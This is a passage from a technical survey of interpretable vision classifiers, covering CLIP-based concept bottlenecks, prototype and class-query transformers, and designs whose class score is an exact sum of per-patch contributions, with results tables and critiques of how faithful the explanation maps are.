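The ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖â − a‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of h, which keeps h sparse. Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a large collection of web images without using labels.

Each entry of h has its own row in W_D, a vector that the entry adds to the reconstruction whenever it is active. The method names each entry by choosing, from 20,000 common English words, the one whose CLIP text vector is closest to this row. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the class from h. The concepts don't depend on the task, so the same layer can be used for every dataset.

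Rao and colleagues compared the methods on CLIP's ViT-B/16.

| Model | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 80.2% | 55.1% | 83.1% |
| Discover-then-Name | 79.5% | 55.1% | 82.1% |
| Label-free method | 75.4% | 50.6% | 77.4% |

Accuracy probably drops so little because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct CLIP's vector. If the reconstruction were perfect, a linear classifier u on CLIP's vector a would give the score u·a = (W_D u)·h, which is a linear classifier on the concept scores h. So the concept scores contain almost all the information in CLIP's vector, and only the sparsity penalty on the classifier lowers accuracy. The high accuracy is not evidence that the concept names are right, because the calculation doesn't use them.

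The names depend heavily on the word list. Two features both named "bridges" responded to different kinds of bridge, and they became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" once those phrases were available. When the list lacked the word "bridge", they became "prague" and "lisbon". In a user study, features whose vectors matched no word closely often had no consistent meaning.

A test on Waterbirds, the dataset with misleading backgrounds, gives better evidence that the concept names are reliable. In the training images, land birds always appear on land and waterbirds on water. Rao and colleagues trained a model with five concepts per class and then kept only the concepts related to birds. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% on waterbirds photographed on land, and from 71.3% to 86.6% on land birds photographed over water. Removing the bird concepts instead cut both to below 29%. The names were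 good enough to separate bird from background, but the test doesn't show whether a more specific name such as "black wing" would be equally reliable.

### Class token, patch tokens or both

On a vision transformer, the designer also has to choose which tokens the concept layer uses. The class token is the obvious choice because the original classifier uses only this token, and CLIP's image vector also comes from it. But a concept score computed from the class token doesn't show where in the image the concept appears. Patch tokens correspond to image locations, but in most classifiers training shapes them only through their effect on the class token.

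Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, extended the label-free method to patch tokens. Their model, SALF-CBM, produces a spatial map for each concept. To get training targets with locations, they drew a red circle at each of 49 positions on a 7 × 7 grid over the image, which makes CLIP focus on the circled region, and recorded CLIP's similarity to every concept each time. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images require about 63 million runs of CLIP's image encoder, but this whole computation is done only once.

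The concept layer then applies the same matrix at every position of the feature grid. For concept m and position p, with z_p for the patch features there, the map is

c_m(p) = u_m · z_p

where u_m is the learned direction for the concept. Pooling turns each map into one concept score, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class.

A user can also edit a map and recompute the class. In one example, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter. Benou and Riklin Raviv raised the maps for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" over the lights, which corrected the prediction. Both concepts came from the list GPT-3 wrote, though a still photograph can't show a light changing color.

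With ResNet backbones, the maps did not reduce accuracy. SALF-CBM reached 75.3% on ImageNet with a sparse final layer, compared with 72.0% for the label-free method and 74.4% for the original features with an equally sparse layer. On CUB it matched the label-free method at about 74.3%.

The ViT-B/16 experiments compared patch tokens alone with patch tokens plus the class token. With a sparse final layer, both versions clearly outperformed the original features. One likely reason is that the sparse layer can place its few weights on any of thousands of concept scores, instead of only 768 features. Without the sparsity limit, the version with the class token was about as accurate as the original model, and the patch-only version was slightly worse. The class token therefore seems to add a little information that the patch tokens lack.

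That information makes the maps harder to interpret. The model attaches the same class token z_cls to the patch features at every position, so the map becomes

c_m(p) = u_m · z_p + v_m · z_cls

The second term, the class token's contribution, is the same at every position. Suppose the patch features contribute 0.1 at one position and 0.3 at another, and the class token contributes 2.0 at both. The map then has values of 2.1 and 2.3, and 2.0 of their 2.2 average comes from the class token. A heat map that stretches this range from dark to bright shows only the small difference between the patches. The concept may appear to come from one region even though its score comes mainly from the class token, which has no location.

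Using patch tokens alone avoids this problem but doesn't make the evidence local, because each patch token already contains information from other patches. The training targets aren't fully local either, because CLIP processes the whole photograph each time and the circle only shifts its focus. Benou and Riklin Raviv found that their ViT-B/16 maps covered the object more closely than raw attention maps did, but this finding concerns only localization and is based on example images.

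### Decoding patch tokens with the class head

SALF-CBM trains a new layer for patch tokens. A quicker method is to take the layer that the model normally applies to the class token and apply it to each patch token. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, did this with several ImageNet classifiers. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, the correct class ranked first out of 1,000 for 67% of patch tokens.

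Patch tokens also carry information from other patches. In ViT-B/32, 72% of the tokens for patches on the object ranked the correct class first, as did 56% of those for background patches. When Vilas and colleagues removed the object patches from the input, 39% of the background tokens still ranked the correct class first, so some of the information came from the surroundings. When they instead blocked attention between patches, the share for all patch tokens fell from 60.73% to 0.12%.

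At the time, it seemed reasonable to expect higher scores on the object than on the background. In October 2026, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this expectation on dozens of pretrained models. For each image, they averaged the correct class's score over the patches on the object (S_obj) and over the background patches (S_bg). Their measure is the share of images for which the object wins:

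A = share of images with S_obj > S_bg

A model counts as aligned if A is at least 66.7%, inverted if A is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. For image–text models such as CLIP, a patch's score is its similarity to a phrase like "a photo of a cat". For models whose training doesn't affect the last layer's patch tokens, the tokens come from the layer before it.

| Model | Training | A |
|---|---|---|
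| ViT-B/16 | Classification | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | Classification | 92.2% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | Without labels, classifier added later | 63.5% |
| ViT-B/16 (SAM) | Classification with a different optimizer | 6.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | Classification | 1.4% |
| SigLIP-B/32 | Images and captions | 22.5% |
| CLIP-L/14 | Images and captions | 4.3% |
| CLIP-B/16 | Images and captions | 2.0% |

DeiT-B/16 and DeiT-S/16 differ mainly in size, yet one was aligned and the other almost perfectly inverted. Every image–text model in the study was inverted, and SigLIP had the highest value among them. The inverted classifiers were still accurate. Registers, the extra tokens that smooth DINOv2's attention maps, don't explain the inversion either.

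A single model can behave differently on different subjects, and an average over a whole dataset can hide the difference. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L/14, for example, the maps were inverted for animals and unexplainable for other objects.

The measure is limited to counting how often the map is brighter on the object than on the background. It doesn't show how much brighter, or compare one part of the object with another. A value of 50% is no better than chance and means the map doesn't reliably separate object from background, while a value of 2% means it separates them almost every time, but with the background brighter.

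To look for causes, Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images, each with an 8 × 8 object somewhere in a 20 × 20 field of noise. The strength of the object relative to the noise had the largest effect. Classifiers tended to become aligned when the object was weak and inverted when it was strong. Image–text models tended to be inverted at both extremes and aligned when the object and noise were about equally strong. Some models with identical settings still ended up in different groups because they started from different random weights.

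### One classifier with two opposite maps

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that training for accuracy can't determine whether a model's maps are aligned or inverted. They use a toy transformer with one attention layer and a classification task for which they can write down the best possible classifier. The toy model can implement this classifier exactly, with the same class scores, in infinitely many ways, some of which give aligned maps and others inverted ones.

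A simplified version with three patches shows how this can happen. Suppose the evidence for "crow" is 6 in the object patch and 1 in each of two background patches. The best classifier needs the total, 8. The model stores each patch's evidence divided by a number α, and the attention layer adds up the stored values and multiplies the sum by α. The class token always receives 8, because α cancels. Each patch token also receives 8, but the residual connection adds this to the patch's stored value, which still depends on α.

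| α | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 8 + 1 = 9 | Aligned |
| −1 | 8 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Inverted |
| 100 | 8 | 8.06 | 8.01 | Almost uniform |

The classifier takes the logarithm of these numbers, which preserves their order. The class token is the same in every row, so the training loss is too.

The inverted row is still informative if read correctly. With α = −1, each patch token holds the evidence from all the other patches, which is what would remain if that patch were removed, so a low score marks an important patch. Someone who assumed that bright patches matter would pick the wrong ones.

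The proof shows that a perfect classifier can have inverted maps, but it doesn't explain why a particular real model has them. The toy model has one layer and a single object, and it needs more feature dimensions than classes, a condition that many real vision transformers don't meet.

A designer can easily make a concept map for "black wing" by comparing CLIP's patch tokens with the phrase's text vector. The same calculation gave Schaffer and colleagues inverted maps for class names, so this map may well be brighter on the sky than on the bird, though they did not test concept words. It is unclear whether the wing would score above or below the rest of the bird. A designer could use CUB's annotated body parts to check this for a given model before showing its maps to anyone.

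The warning applies to some methods more than others. V2C-CBM and Discover-then-Name compute their class scores from CLIP's vector for the whole image, so an inverted patch map wouldn't change their predictions. It would only mislead readers of a map added afterward. SALF-CBM also uses CLIP's whole-image vector, once for each circle, and learns its own layer for the patch tokens. That layer can correct an inversion during training.

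### Adding image features to the concepts

The methods so far try to make the class depend on concept scores alone. Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, argue that this discards valuable information in medical images. Their model starts with the label-free method on a vision transformer, then gives the final classifier both the image features and the concept scores:

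F(x) = [f(x), W_c f(x)]

For skin lesions, the Vision Concept Transformer (VCT) joins 768 image features to 79 concept scores. Its stable version, SVCT, also adds random noise to the input tokens, then cleans them with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. This is meant to keep small changes in the image from changing the explanation.

The next table combines their results on four medical datasets.

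| What the classifier uses | Skin lesions | Lung CT | Blood cells | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image features only | 99.13% | 81.62% | 97.05% | 99.70% |
| Concept scores only | 93.61% | 79.75% | 94.97% | 97.50% |
| Concept scores only, with noise and denoising | 94.32% | 79.88% | 95.02% | 97.32% |
| Both | 99.00% | 81.23% | 96.81% | 99.40% |
| Both, with noise and denoising (SVCT) | 99.05% | 81.37% | 96.96% | 99.50% |

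SVCT is slightly less accurate on all four datasets than the ordinary transformer, which uses no concepts. Fusion accounts for nearly all of SVCT's lead over the concept-only model. The accuracy figures are therefore what we would expect if the concept scores contributed nothing.

The algebra points the same way. The concept scores are a linear function of the image features, so they tell a linear classifier nothing it doesn't already have. If W₁ holds the weights on the image features and W₂ the weights on the concepts, the class scores are

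W₁ f(x) + W₂ W_c f(x) = (W₁ + W₂ W_c) f(x)

Any change in W₂ can be offset by a change in W₁. Suppose an image feature has a value of 2 and a concept score is always three times the feature, which makes it 6. A class score of 6 could come from the concept alone, from three times the image feature with a concept weight of zero, or from six times the image feature minus the concept, which makes the concept evidence against the class. All three versions make the same prediction for every image, but the concept's contribution in this example is 6, 0 or −6. The sparsity penalty in training will favor one version because it prefers small weights, which is not evidence about what the diagnosis depends on.

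Fusion thus gives up the main claim of a bottleneck, that the concepts explain the class because the class is predicted from them alone. The model still lists concepts next to its diagnosis, but the diagnosis may not depend on them, because the image features provide a bypass of the kind Koh and colleagues warned about. Hu and colleagues show examples in which correcting a concept changed the diagnosis, so the concepts have some influence in those cases.

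The noise and denoising are meant to keep the concepts stable when the input changes slightly. Hu and colleagues altered images slightly with an attack designed to mislead the model, then measured how far the concept vector moved relative to its original length. At the strongest setting on skin lesions, the change was 0.40 for the label-free model, 0.46 with fusion alone and 0.17 for SVCT. On lung CT scans, the figures were 0.72, 0.89 and 0.71, so even SVCT's concepts changed a great deal. Fusion alone didn't improve stability on either dataset. According to the paper, adding noise and denoising to the label-free model gives about the same stability as SVCT.

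Under the same attack, SVCT classified 97.2% of the skin lesions correctly, compared with 88.7% for the label-free model. The denoising's share of this gain is less clear, because the paper gives two accuracies for fusion alone, 95.3% in its main results and 92.6% in a later comparison.

Hu and colleagues treat stability as part of faithfulness and prove that, with enough noise, most of the top-ranked concepts stay the same under small changes to the image. This helps a doctor who would otherwise get different reasons for two nearly identical scans. But the proof doesn't address whether the diagnosis depends on the concepts, and a model that listed the same five concepts for every patient would be perfectly stable.

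Tapli and colleagues use a different method to improve accuracy. They keep the concept scores as the classifier's only input, add a nonlinear step before the scores so that the layers can't merge into one, and train the classifier to imitate a linear model that uses the image features directly. The image features therefore influence what the classifier learns, but it doesn't receive them when it makes a prediction.

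## Prototype parts and class queries in vision transformers

A bottleneck model can mislead people by giving a useful score the wrong name. Some designs show the visual evidence itself instead of naming it. Prototype models compare parts of an image with learned example parts and explain a prediction by showing the matching pairs, such as part of the photograph beside a similar part of a known crow. Class-query models learn one vector for each class and show which patches that vector attends to.

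Explanations based on prototype parts and class queries both highlight image patches, but patch tokens also carry information from elsewhere in the image. When a wing is highlighted for "crow", the evidence may be the wing itself or another part of the image whose information is stored in the wing's tokens.

### The prototype score

Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet for convolutional networks in 2019. It learns several prototypes for each class, typically ten. Each prototype is a vector that the model can compare with the features of any patch. Prototypes usually have no names, though Huang and colleagues also use them in a concept bottleneck.

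As Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoPFormer*, describe it, the model computes the similarity between prototype pᵢ and the feature vector xₙ of every patch n, keeps only the highest value, and passes the results to a linear layer:

sᵢ = max over n of sim(xₙ, pᵢ)
score_c = Σᵢ Ω_ci sᵢ

The weight Ω_ci starts at 1 if prototype i belongs to class c and at −0.5 if it belongs to another class. The next table gives a worked example for an image with three patches and two prototypes per class.

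| Prototype | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Score sᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Crow 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gull 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gull 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The crow score is 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.1, and the gull score is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.05.

Each prototype affects the class score only through its best-matching patch, so a heat map of its similarity to all patches includes values that the score doesn't use. Using only the maximum similarity also complicates the deletion test. If we remove patch 3, the score of "Crow 2" falls only from 0.6 to 0.4, because patch 2 becomes the best match. The drop measures the gap between the two best matches, not patch 3's whole contribution.

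Two extra loss terms in training draw patches toward the prototypes of their own class and away from those of other classes. Every few rounds, the method replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from a training image. This step, called projection, lets a designer show a prototype as a picture. Without it, a prototype is a learned vector that may be quite unlike even the nearest real patch.

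### ProtoPFormer

To use ProtoPNet with a vision transformer, Xue and colleagues dropped the class token and compared the prototypes with the final patch tokens. The best matches were often scattered across the image. In a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, for example, two prototypes matched the background. The researchers call this problem "distraction" and attribute it to attention mixing information across tokens.

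Later findings make this explanation plausible, although they don't concern prototypes. Vilas and colleagues showed that background tokens often carry class information, so a background patch could easily be the best match for a class's prototype. Schaffer and colleagues found inverted maps in models including DeiT-S, one of the backbones Xue and colleagues used.

ProtoPFormer uses both kinds of token. It compares global prototypes with the class token and local prototypes with the patch tokens, then adds the two sets of class scores with fixed weights. It also has two mechanisms for keeping the local prototypes on the object:

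- A mask removes patches that probably show background. The model uses attention rollout to estimate each patch's influence on the class token and keeps the top 81 of 196 patches for birds and dogs, or 121 for cars, which fill more of the picture. The last layer ignores the other patches, and local prototypes can't match them.
- A loss term makes the similarity maps compact. It fits a two-dimensional bell curve to each map and penalizes a wide spread. It also penalizes prototypes of the same class whose maps have nearly the same center.

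Neither the mask nor the loss makes the evidence local. The mask blocks attention to the background only in the last layer, after eleven layers of DeiT have mixed information across the tokens. The loss rewards a compact bright spot on the bird's head even if the information in that token came from elsewhere in the image.

The global prototypes also contribute evidence that is not tied to a specific part of the image. In one example, classification using the local prototypes put a scissor-tailed flycatcher in the wrong genus, and adding the global prototypes corrected the error. Someone shown only the local matches would have seen evidence for the wrong bird.

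Xue and colleagues tested the model in 2022 on CUB and on images of 120 dog breeds and 196 car models, with three small vision transformers as backbones. The figures are accuracies averaged over six runs. TesNet is a refinement of ProtoPNet.

| Backbone and dataset | Plain backbone | TesNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoPFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, CUB | 80.57% | 77.72% | 81.36% | 82.26% |
| DeiT-Ti, dogs | 81.05% | 76.54% | 81.47% | 82.20% |
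| DeiT-Ti, cars | 86.21% | 84.69% | 86.84% | 88.48% |
| DeiT-S, CUB | 84.28% | 81.36% | 84.04% | 84.85% |
| DeiT-S, dogs | 89.00% | 75.08% | 86.85% | 89.97% |
| DeiT-S, cars | 90.06% | 87.31% | 88.21% | 90.86% |
| CaiT-XXS-24, CUB | 83.95% | 81.52% | 84.02% | 84.79% |
| CaiT-XXS-24, dogs | 85.62% | 77.01% | 84.62% | 86.26% |
| CaiT-XXS-24, cars | 90.19% | 88.12% | 88.87% | 91.04% |

TesNet was 1.5 to 13.9 points less accurate than the plain backbone, and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, was 12 to 17 points less accurate. ProtoPNet did much better, beating the plain backbone in four of the nine cases. Xue and colleagues had removed projection and the two prototype losses from both ProtoPNet and TesNet because the models were more accurate without them, so the full methods would presumably have scored lower.

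ProtoPFormer was more accurate than the plain backbone in all nine cases, but it also omits projection, so its prototypes don't correspond to any real patch. This weakens the claim that "this looks like that". Xue and colleagues support their claim of better focus with example images rather than a deletion test. The mask may matter little for accuracy, which stayed between 81.9% and 82.3% on CUB as the number of patches kept varied from 64 to 144.

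### ProtoViT

In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) object that a model without projection has no well-defined examples to compare an image with. They suspect that projection hurt earlier transformer versions because the learned prototypes were too far from any real patch. Their model, ProtoViT, restores projection but first trains the prototypes to stay close to real patches.

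Each ProtoViT prototype consists of four smaller vectors that match four different patches. The model picks the vector and patch with the highest cosine similarity, then the next-best pair among the neighboring patches, and so on until every vector has a patch. The prototype's score is the sum of the four similarities. For example, similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 give a score of 3.2. Training can drop a vector that doesn't fit with the others. Without the vector that scored 0.7, the prototype's score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8) × 4/3 ≈ 3.3, where the factor of 4/3 makes up for the missing vector.

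The restriction to neighboring patches prevents some odd matches. Without it, a prototype for the slim beak of a least tern also matched the bird's slim feet.

ProtoViT reached 85.4% accuracy on CUB with DeiT-S and 85.8% with CaiT-XXS-24, slightly higher than ProtoPFormer. But Ma and colleagues used cropped photographs for ProtoViT, while the figures they list for ProtoPFormer and the plain backbones come from uncropped ones, so it's unclear from these figures whether projection still reduces accuracy.

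The vectors that ProtoViT compares are not ordinary patch tokens. It subtracts the class token from each one:

fₙ = zₙ − z_cls

This puts information about the whole image into every comparison. To test how this affects the maps, Ma and colleagues altered images slightly with a gradient-based attack and measured how far each prototype's highlighted region moved.

| Model | CUB accuracy before the attack | Change in location (lower is better) |
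|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on ResNet-34 | 76.4% | 24.0% |
| TesNet on ResNet-34 | 81.6% | 16.0% |
| ProtoViT on DeiT-S | 85.4% | 21.7% |
| ProtoViT without the class token | 84.1% | 17.8% |

Including the class token made the model more accurate but its maps less stable, as we would expect if some useful information is not local. ProtoViT's maps were about as stable as those of the convolutional models, though TesNet's were more stable. As Ma and colleagues point out, deep convolutional features can also depend on the whole image, so this comparison doesn't show that the evidence is local in either kind of model.

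They also masked the patches that a prototype had matched and looked at what it matched next. A prototype for a red belly, for instance, might match a red back instead. At least in such examples, the original match evidently depended on the belly's pixels, but the prototype seems to respond to red plumage in general. A person who saw only the original match could easily give the prototype too specific a name.

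### INTR: one query for each class

In *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) present INTR, a model that learns one query vector for each class instead of starting from example parts. A ResNet-50 and a transformer encoder turn the image into a grid of features, and the queries pass through six decoder layers. In each layer, the queries exchange information with one another and then attend to the image features.

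At the end, one learned vector w turns each query's output into the score for its class. All classes share this vector, whereas an ordinary classifier has separate weights for each class. If we consider a single cross-attention step and leave out everything else in the decoder, the class score is

score_c = Σₙ α_cn sₙ, with sₙ = w·vₙ

Here α_cn is the attention weight of class c on patch n, and vₙ is the patch's value vector. The number sₙ is the same for every class, so two classes can get different scores only if their attention differs.

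| Patch | sₙ | Crow attention | Crow contribution | Gull attention | Gull contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

An attention weight still doesn't measure how much a patch contributes to the class score. The gull map is brightest at patch B, although patch A adds more to the gull score. Paul and colleagues display only the attention weights, arguing that the winning class must attend to patches with high sₙ.

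Their argument is weaker still for the full model, because its residual connections add each class's own query to the content that attention collected. A small network then processes the sum and can treat the same content differently for different classes, much as separate class weights would. Two classes with identical attention maps can therefore get different scores. Sharing w across classes may still help in practice. When Paul and colleagues gave each class its own vector instead, the attention maps in their example became less distinct.

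The INTR experiments also used edited photographs to test whether the model uses the features it highlights. When the red spots were removed from a red-winged blackbird's wings, INTR no longer recognized the species. When a Baltimore oriole's belly was recolored to resemble an orchard oriole's, the prediction changed to orchard oriole. The attention also changed sharply at the edited parts. These edits are much more local than the recoloring of the cardinal in the Concept Transformer experiments, so they are better evidence that the predictions depend on the edited parts. But there were only a few examples, and no similar edits elsewhere on the bird for comparison.

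INTR's deletion results look even stronger, but Paul and colleagues measured how the erasures affected a separate ResNet-50, not INTR. On 3,582 CUB images, INTR's maps had a deletion area of 0.01, compared with 0.31 for Grad-CAM and 0.30 for RISE. The test shows that INTR highlights regions that the ResNet-50 relies on, which is little evidence that the maps are faithful to INTR. The 0.01 figure is also surprising, because it implies that the ResNet-50 stopped recognizing the birds almost as soon as the erasing began.

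A small study provides evidence of plausibility. Seven people listed the attributes they thought the maps captured. By majority vote, they identified 74.7% of the attributes from INTR's maps and 42.2% from ProtoPFormer's.

INTR reached 71.8% accuracy on CUB, compared with 83.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Paul and colleagues suspect that small birds and complex backgrounds reduce its accuracy, because it reached 97.4% on another bird dataset with tighter crops, close to ResNet-50's 98.5%. Using a very large vision transformer as the encoder raised INTR's accuracy on CUB to 83.2%.

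Because the queries exchange information, the explanation also depends on which classes are included. When Paul and colleagues blanked out all queries except those for the butterfly *Heliconius melpomene* and a close lookalike, the map for a photograph of *H. melpomene* changed to highlight small wing patterns that biologists use to tell the two apart. A map made with all classes present may therefore leave out the detail that separates the two most likely classes.

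### Prompt-CAM: class prompts on a frozen transformer

Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPT-CAM*, use the same scoring rule with a frozen pretrained vision transformer. The main version of Prompt-CAM adds one learned prompt per class just before the last layer. In that layer, the prompts attend to the patch tokens, and a shared vector w turns each prompt's output into a class score. Other learned prompts, not tied to any class, enter the earlier layers and adapt the backbone to the new images.

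Chowdhury and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier can take a "detour" around its attention map. Its class score, in simplified form, is

score_c = Σₙ αₙ (w_c·vₙ)

Suppose that every patch has the same value vector v, and that v describes the whole bird. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the score for class c is w_c·v no matter where the model attends, so the prediction can be right even if the attention map is meaningless. Prompt-CAM uses the same w for every class, so these value vectors would give every class the same score, w·v. To distinguish classes, its class prompts have to attend to different places.

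This argument rules out one indirect route for information, but not all of them. For example, earlier layers could recognize a crow and store that information in the token of a sky patch. If this token has a high sₙ and its key matches the crow prompt, the model predicts "crow" and the map highlights the sky. This is conceivable because the prompts in the earlier layers can change the patch tokens, and the high-norm background tokens of large DINOv2 models may already store such information. The argument also leaves out the residual connections and the small network in the last layer, as does the argument for INTR.

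To find out which of the attention heads matter most, Chowdhury and colleagues use a procedure that tests the model directly:

1. Choose an image that the model classifies correctly.
2. For one head at a time, replace the correct class's attention with equal weights on all patches and compute the class score again.
3. Blur the head whose replacement leaves the highest score, since the model needs it least.
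4. Repeat with the remaining heads until the prediction becomes wrong. The last heads to go are enough for a correct prediction.

Replacing a head's attention with equal weights is more informative than choosing the brightest maps, because it measures how each head affects the model's score. But it doesn't remove any patches from the image, so it can show that where a head attends matters without showing whether the pixels there are the evidence.

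The class prompts can also help explain errors, because each class has its own map. For a photograph of a Baltimore oriole, the oriole prompt attends mainly to the orange belly and black wings, while the bronzed cowbird prompt attends to the black wings and the head. Chowdhury and colleagues accept that the restricted design will reduce accuracy somewhat. They consider this unavoidable, because a model trained only for accuracy will learn shortcuts that are useless for studying the species.

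### ComFe: five prototypes for any number of classes

INTR uses one query per class, and its queries attend to one another, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of classes. Each head makes 40,000 comparisons for 200 bird species and a million for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) uses five queries regardless of the number of classes, which requires 25 comparisons.

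ComFe places a two-layer transformer decoder on a frozen DINOv2 backbone. The decoder turns the five queries into five image prototypes, vectors that each summarize one region of the current image. For CUB, one typically covers the bird's head, one the wings and tail, one the body, and two the background. The model compares the image prototypes with learned class prototypes, three for each class and the same total number for "background". ImageNet needs 6,000 class prototypes, but they add little computation because they take no part in attention.

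The probability that patch n shows class c is

p(c | n) = Σⱼ aₙⱼ b_jc

where aₙⱼ is the share of patch n that belongs to image prototype j, and b_jc is the probability that this prototype shows class c. For example, if a patch belongs 90% to the body region and 10% to the background, and these regions have crow probabilities of 0.8 and 0, the patch gets 0.72. The highest value over all patches becomes the image's score for the class. Patches in the same region get similar values, so the map usually marks a whole region and can't single out a detail within it, such as a red spot on a wing.

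ComFe reached 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet with the smallest DINOv2 backbone, compared with 81.1% for a linear classifier. With the large backbone, the figures were 86.7% and 86.3%. On CUB, ComFe with the smallest backbone was slightly less accurate than the linear classifier (87.6% against 88.1%) but more accurate than ProtoPFormer with similarly small backbones. ComFe's decoder adds 8 million weights to the smallest backbone, so the gain on ImageNet may come from the larger classifier rather than the prototypes.

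Mannix and colleagues describe ComFe as the first interpretable approach they know of that works at ImageNet scale. The label-free concept bottleneck had already covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes in 2023, so the claim can be true only of prototype-based models.

The evidence for ComFe's faithfulness consists of edited pet photographs. Removing regions that ComFe had marked as unimportant hardly changed its output. When the important regions were removed, the model no longer recognized any class with confidence. These edits are a suitable test because they change the image itself, but the paper shows only a few examples.

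A highlighted patch can also be one that the backbone uses only for storage. With the large DINOv2 backbone, some of the patches that ComFe marked as important contained no part of the object. This stopped with a version of the backbone that has registers, and ImageNet accuracy rose to 87.2%. On photographs of food, some random initializations produced models that classified accurately from background regions, although models that marked the food tended to do better.

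Mannix and colleagues compare two photographs of white plates, one with churros and one with a burger. When they grouped the patch tokens by similarity, the two plates ended up in different groups. The plates look alike, so the difference probably comes from the food on them. A classifier could identify the churros from the plate's tokens, and its map would correctly show which tokens it used, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model recognizes churros by their plate. Erasing the plate and the churros in separate tests would show which one the prediction depends on.

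## Transformers whose class score is an exact sum of contributions

INTR, Prompt-CAM and ProtoPFormer all highlight patch tokens, which also carry information from the rest of the image. Other designs change the network itself so that the class score equals a sum with one term for each patch, pixel or concept. The Concept Transformer's score is such a sum only for its last step. The designs in this section extend the sum further back through the network, ideally to the pixels.

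### A transformer whose patches do not mix

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built the Hindered Transformer (HiT) by removing connections from a vision transformer. Patch tokens no longer attend to anything. The class token attends to the patches but not to itself, and it skips the small two-layer network. With t for the class token and z for the patch tokens, and leaving out normalization, a layer computes

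t_new = t + attention(t, z)
z_new = z + MLP(z)

The two-layer network processes every patch token separately, so each token depends only on its own patch and position. The class token only ever has things added to it. After the last layer it equals its starting value plus the value vectors it collected along the way, and a linear classifier turns that sum into a sum of scores:

score_c = Σ_l Σ_p α_lp (w_c·v_lp) + constant

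Here α_lp is the attention weight on patch p in layer l, v_lp is the patch's value vector, and w_c holds the classifier's weights for class c. With several heads, the sum also includes each head's terms. If a wing patch adds 0.4 to the crow score in layer 11 and 0.9 in layer 12, its value on the map is 1.3 plus an equal share of the constant.

The next table shows the loss in accuracy. DeiT-B and DeiT3-B are ordinary transformers of the same size, and HiT's training largely followed the DeiT3 recipe.

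| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Dogs | Cars | Aircraft | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 81.1% | 84.9% | 93.4% | 93.0% | 84.9% | 95.1% |
| DeiT3-B | 83.6% | 84.9% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 95.0% |
| HiT-B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 86.8% | 86.2% | 79.8% | 88.6% |

HiT-B loses between 5 and 9 points everywhere, and even this accuracy depends on mixing neighboring patches a little. HiT starts with patches of 8 × 8 pixels and twice averages each 2 × 2 block of tokens into one, so its last tokens each cover 32 × 32 pixels. Without this pooling, ImageNet accuracy falls to 71.5%. In a smaller variant, replacing the averages with 3 × 3 convolutions raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but convolutions mix information between tokens, which HiT was built to avoid.

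Pooling also makes the map less exact than it looks. HiT divides a pooled token's contribution equally among the four tokens averaged to form it. This equal split is a convention, because the two-layer networks that follow the averaging are nonlinear. In the last layers, where most of the evidence comes from, the sum is exact for whole 32 × 32 blocks but does not show which part of a block mattered.

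Jeanneret and colleagues tested the maps by deletion and insertion. On ImageNet, they compared three maps of the same HiT model without pooling.

| Map | Insertion, gray start | Deletion, gray fill | Insertion, blurred start | Deletion, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiT's own contributions | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Attention rollout | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

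Higher scores are better for insertion and lower scores for deletion. HiT's contributions score best on all four tests by a wide margin, under both replacements. With pooling, the lead is smaller, and on the pet photographs Grad-CAM ties with HiT when insertion uses blurring.

In another result, on CUB, the map's center of mass fell inside the bird's bounding box for 93.4% of test images. This is weaker than it sounds, because even a completely uniform map has its center of mass in the middle of the photograph, where most photographers put the bird.

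### The B-cos transformation

HiT gets its exact sum by removing interactions, while B-cos networks keep them and change the arithmetic of each unit. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the B-cos approach from convolutional networks to most of the common image classifiers.

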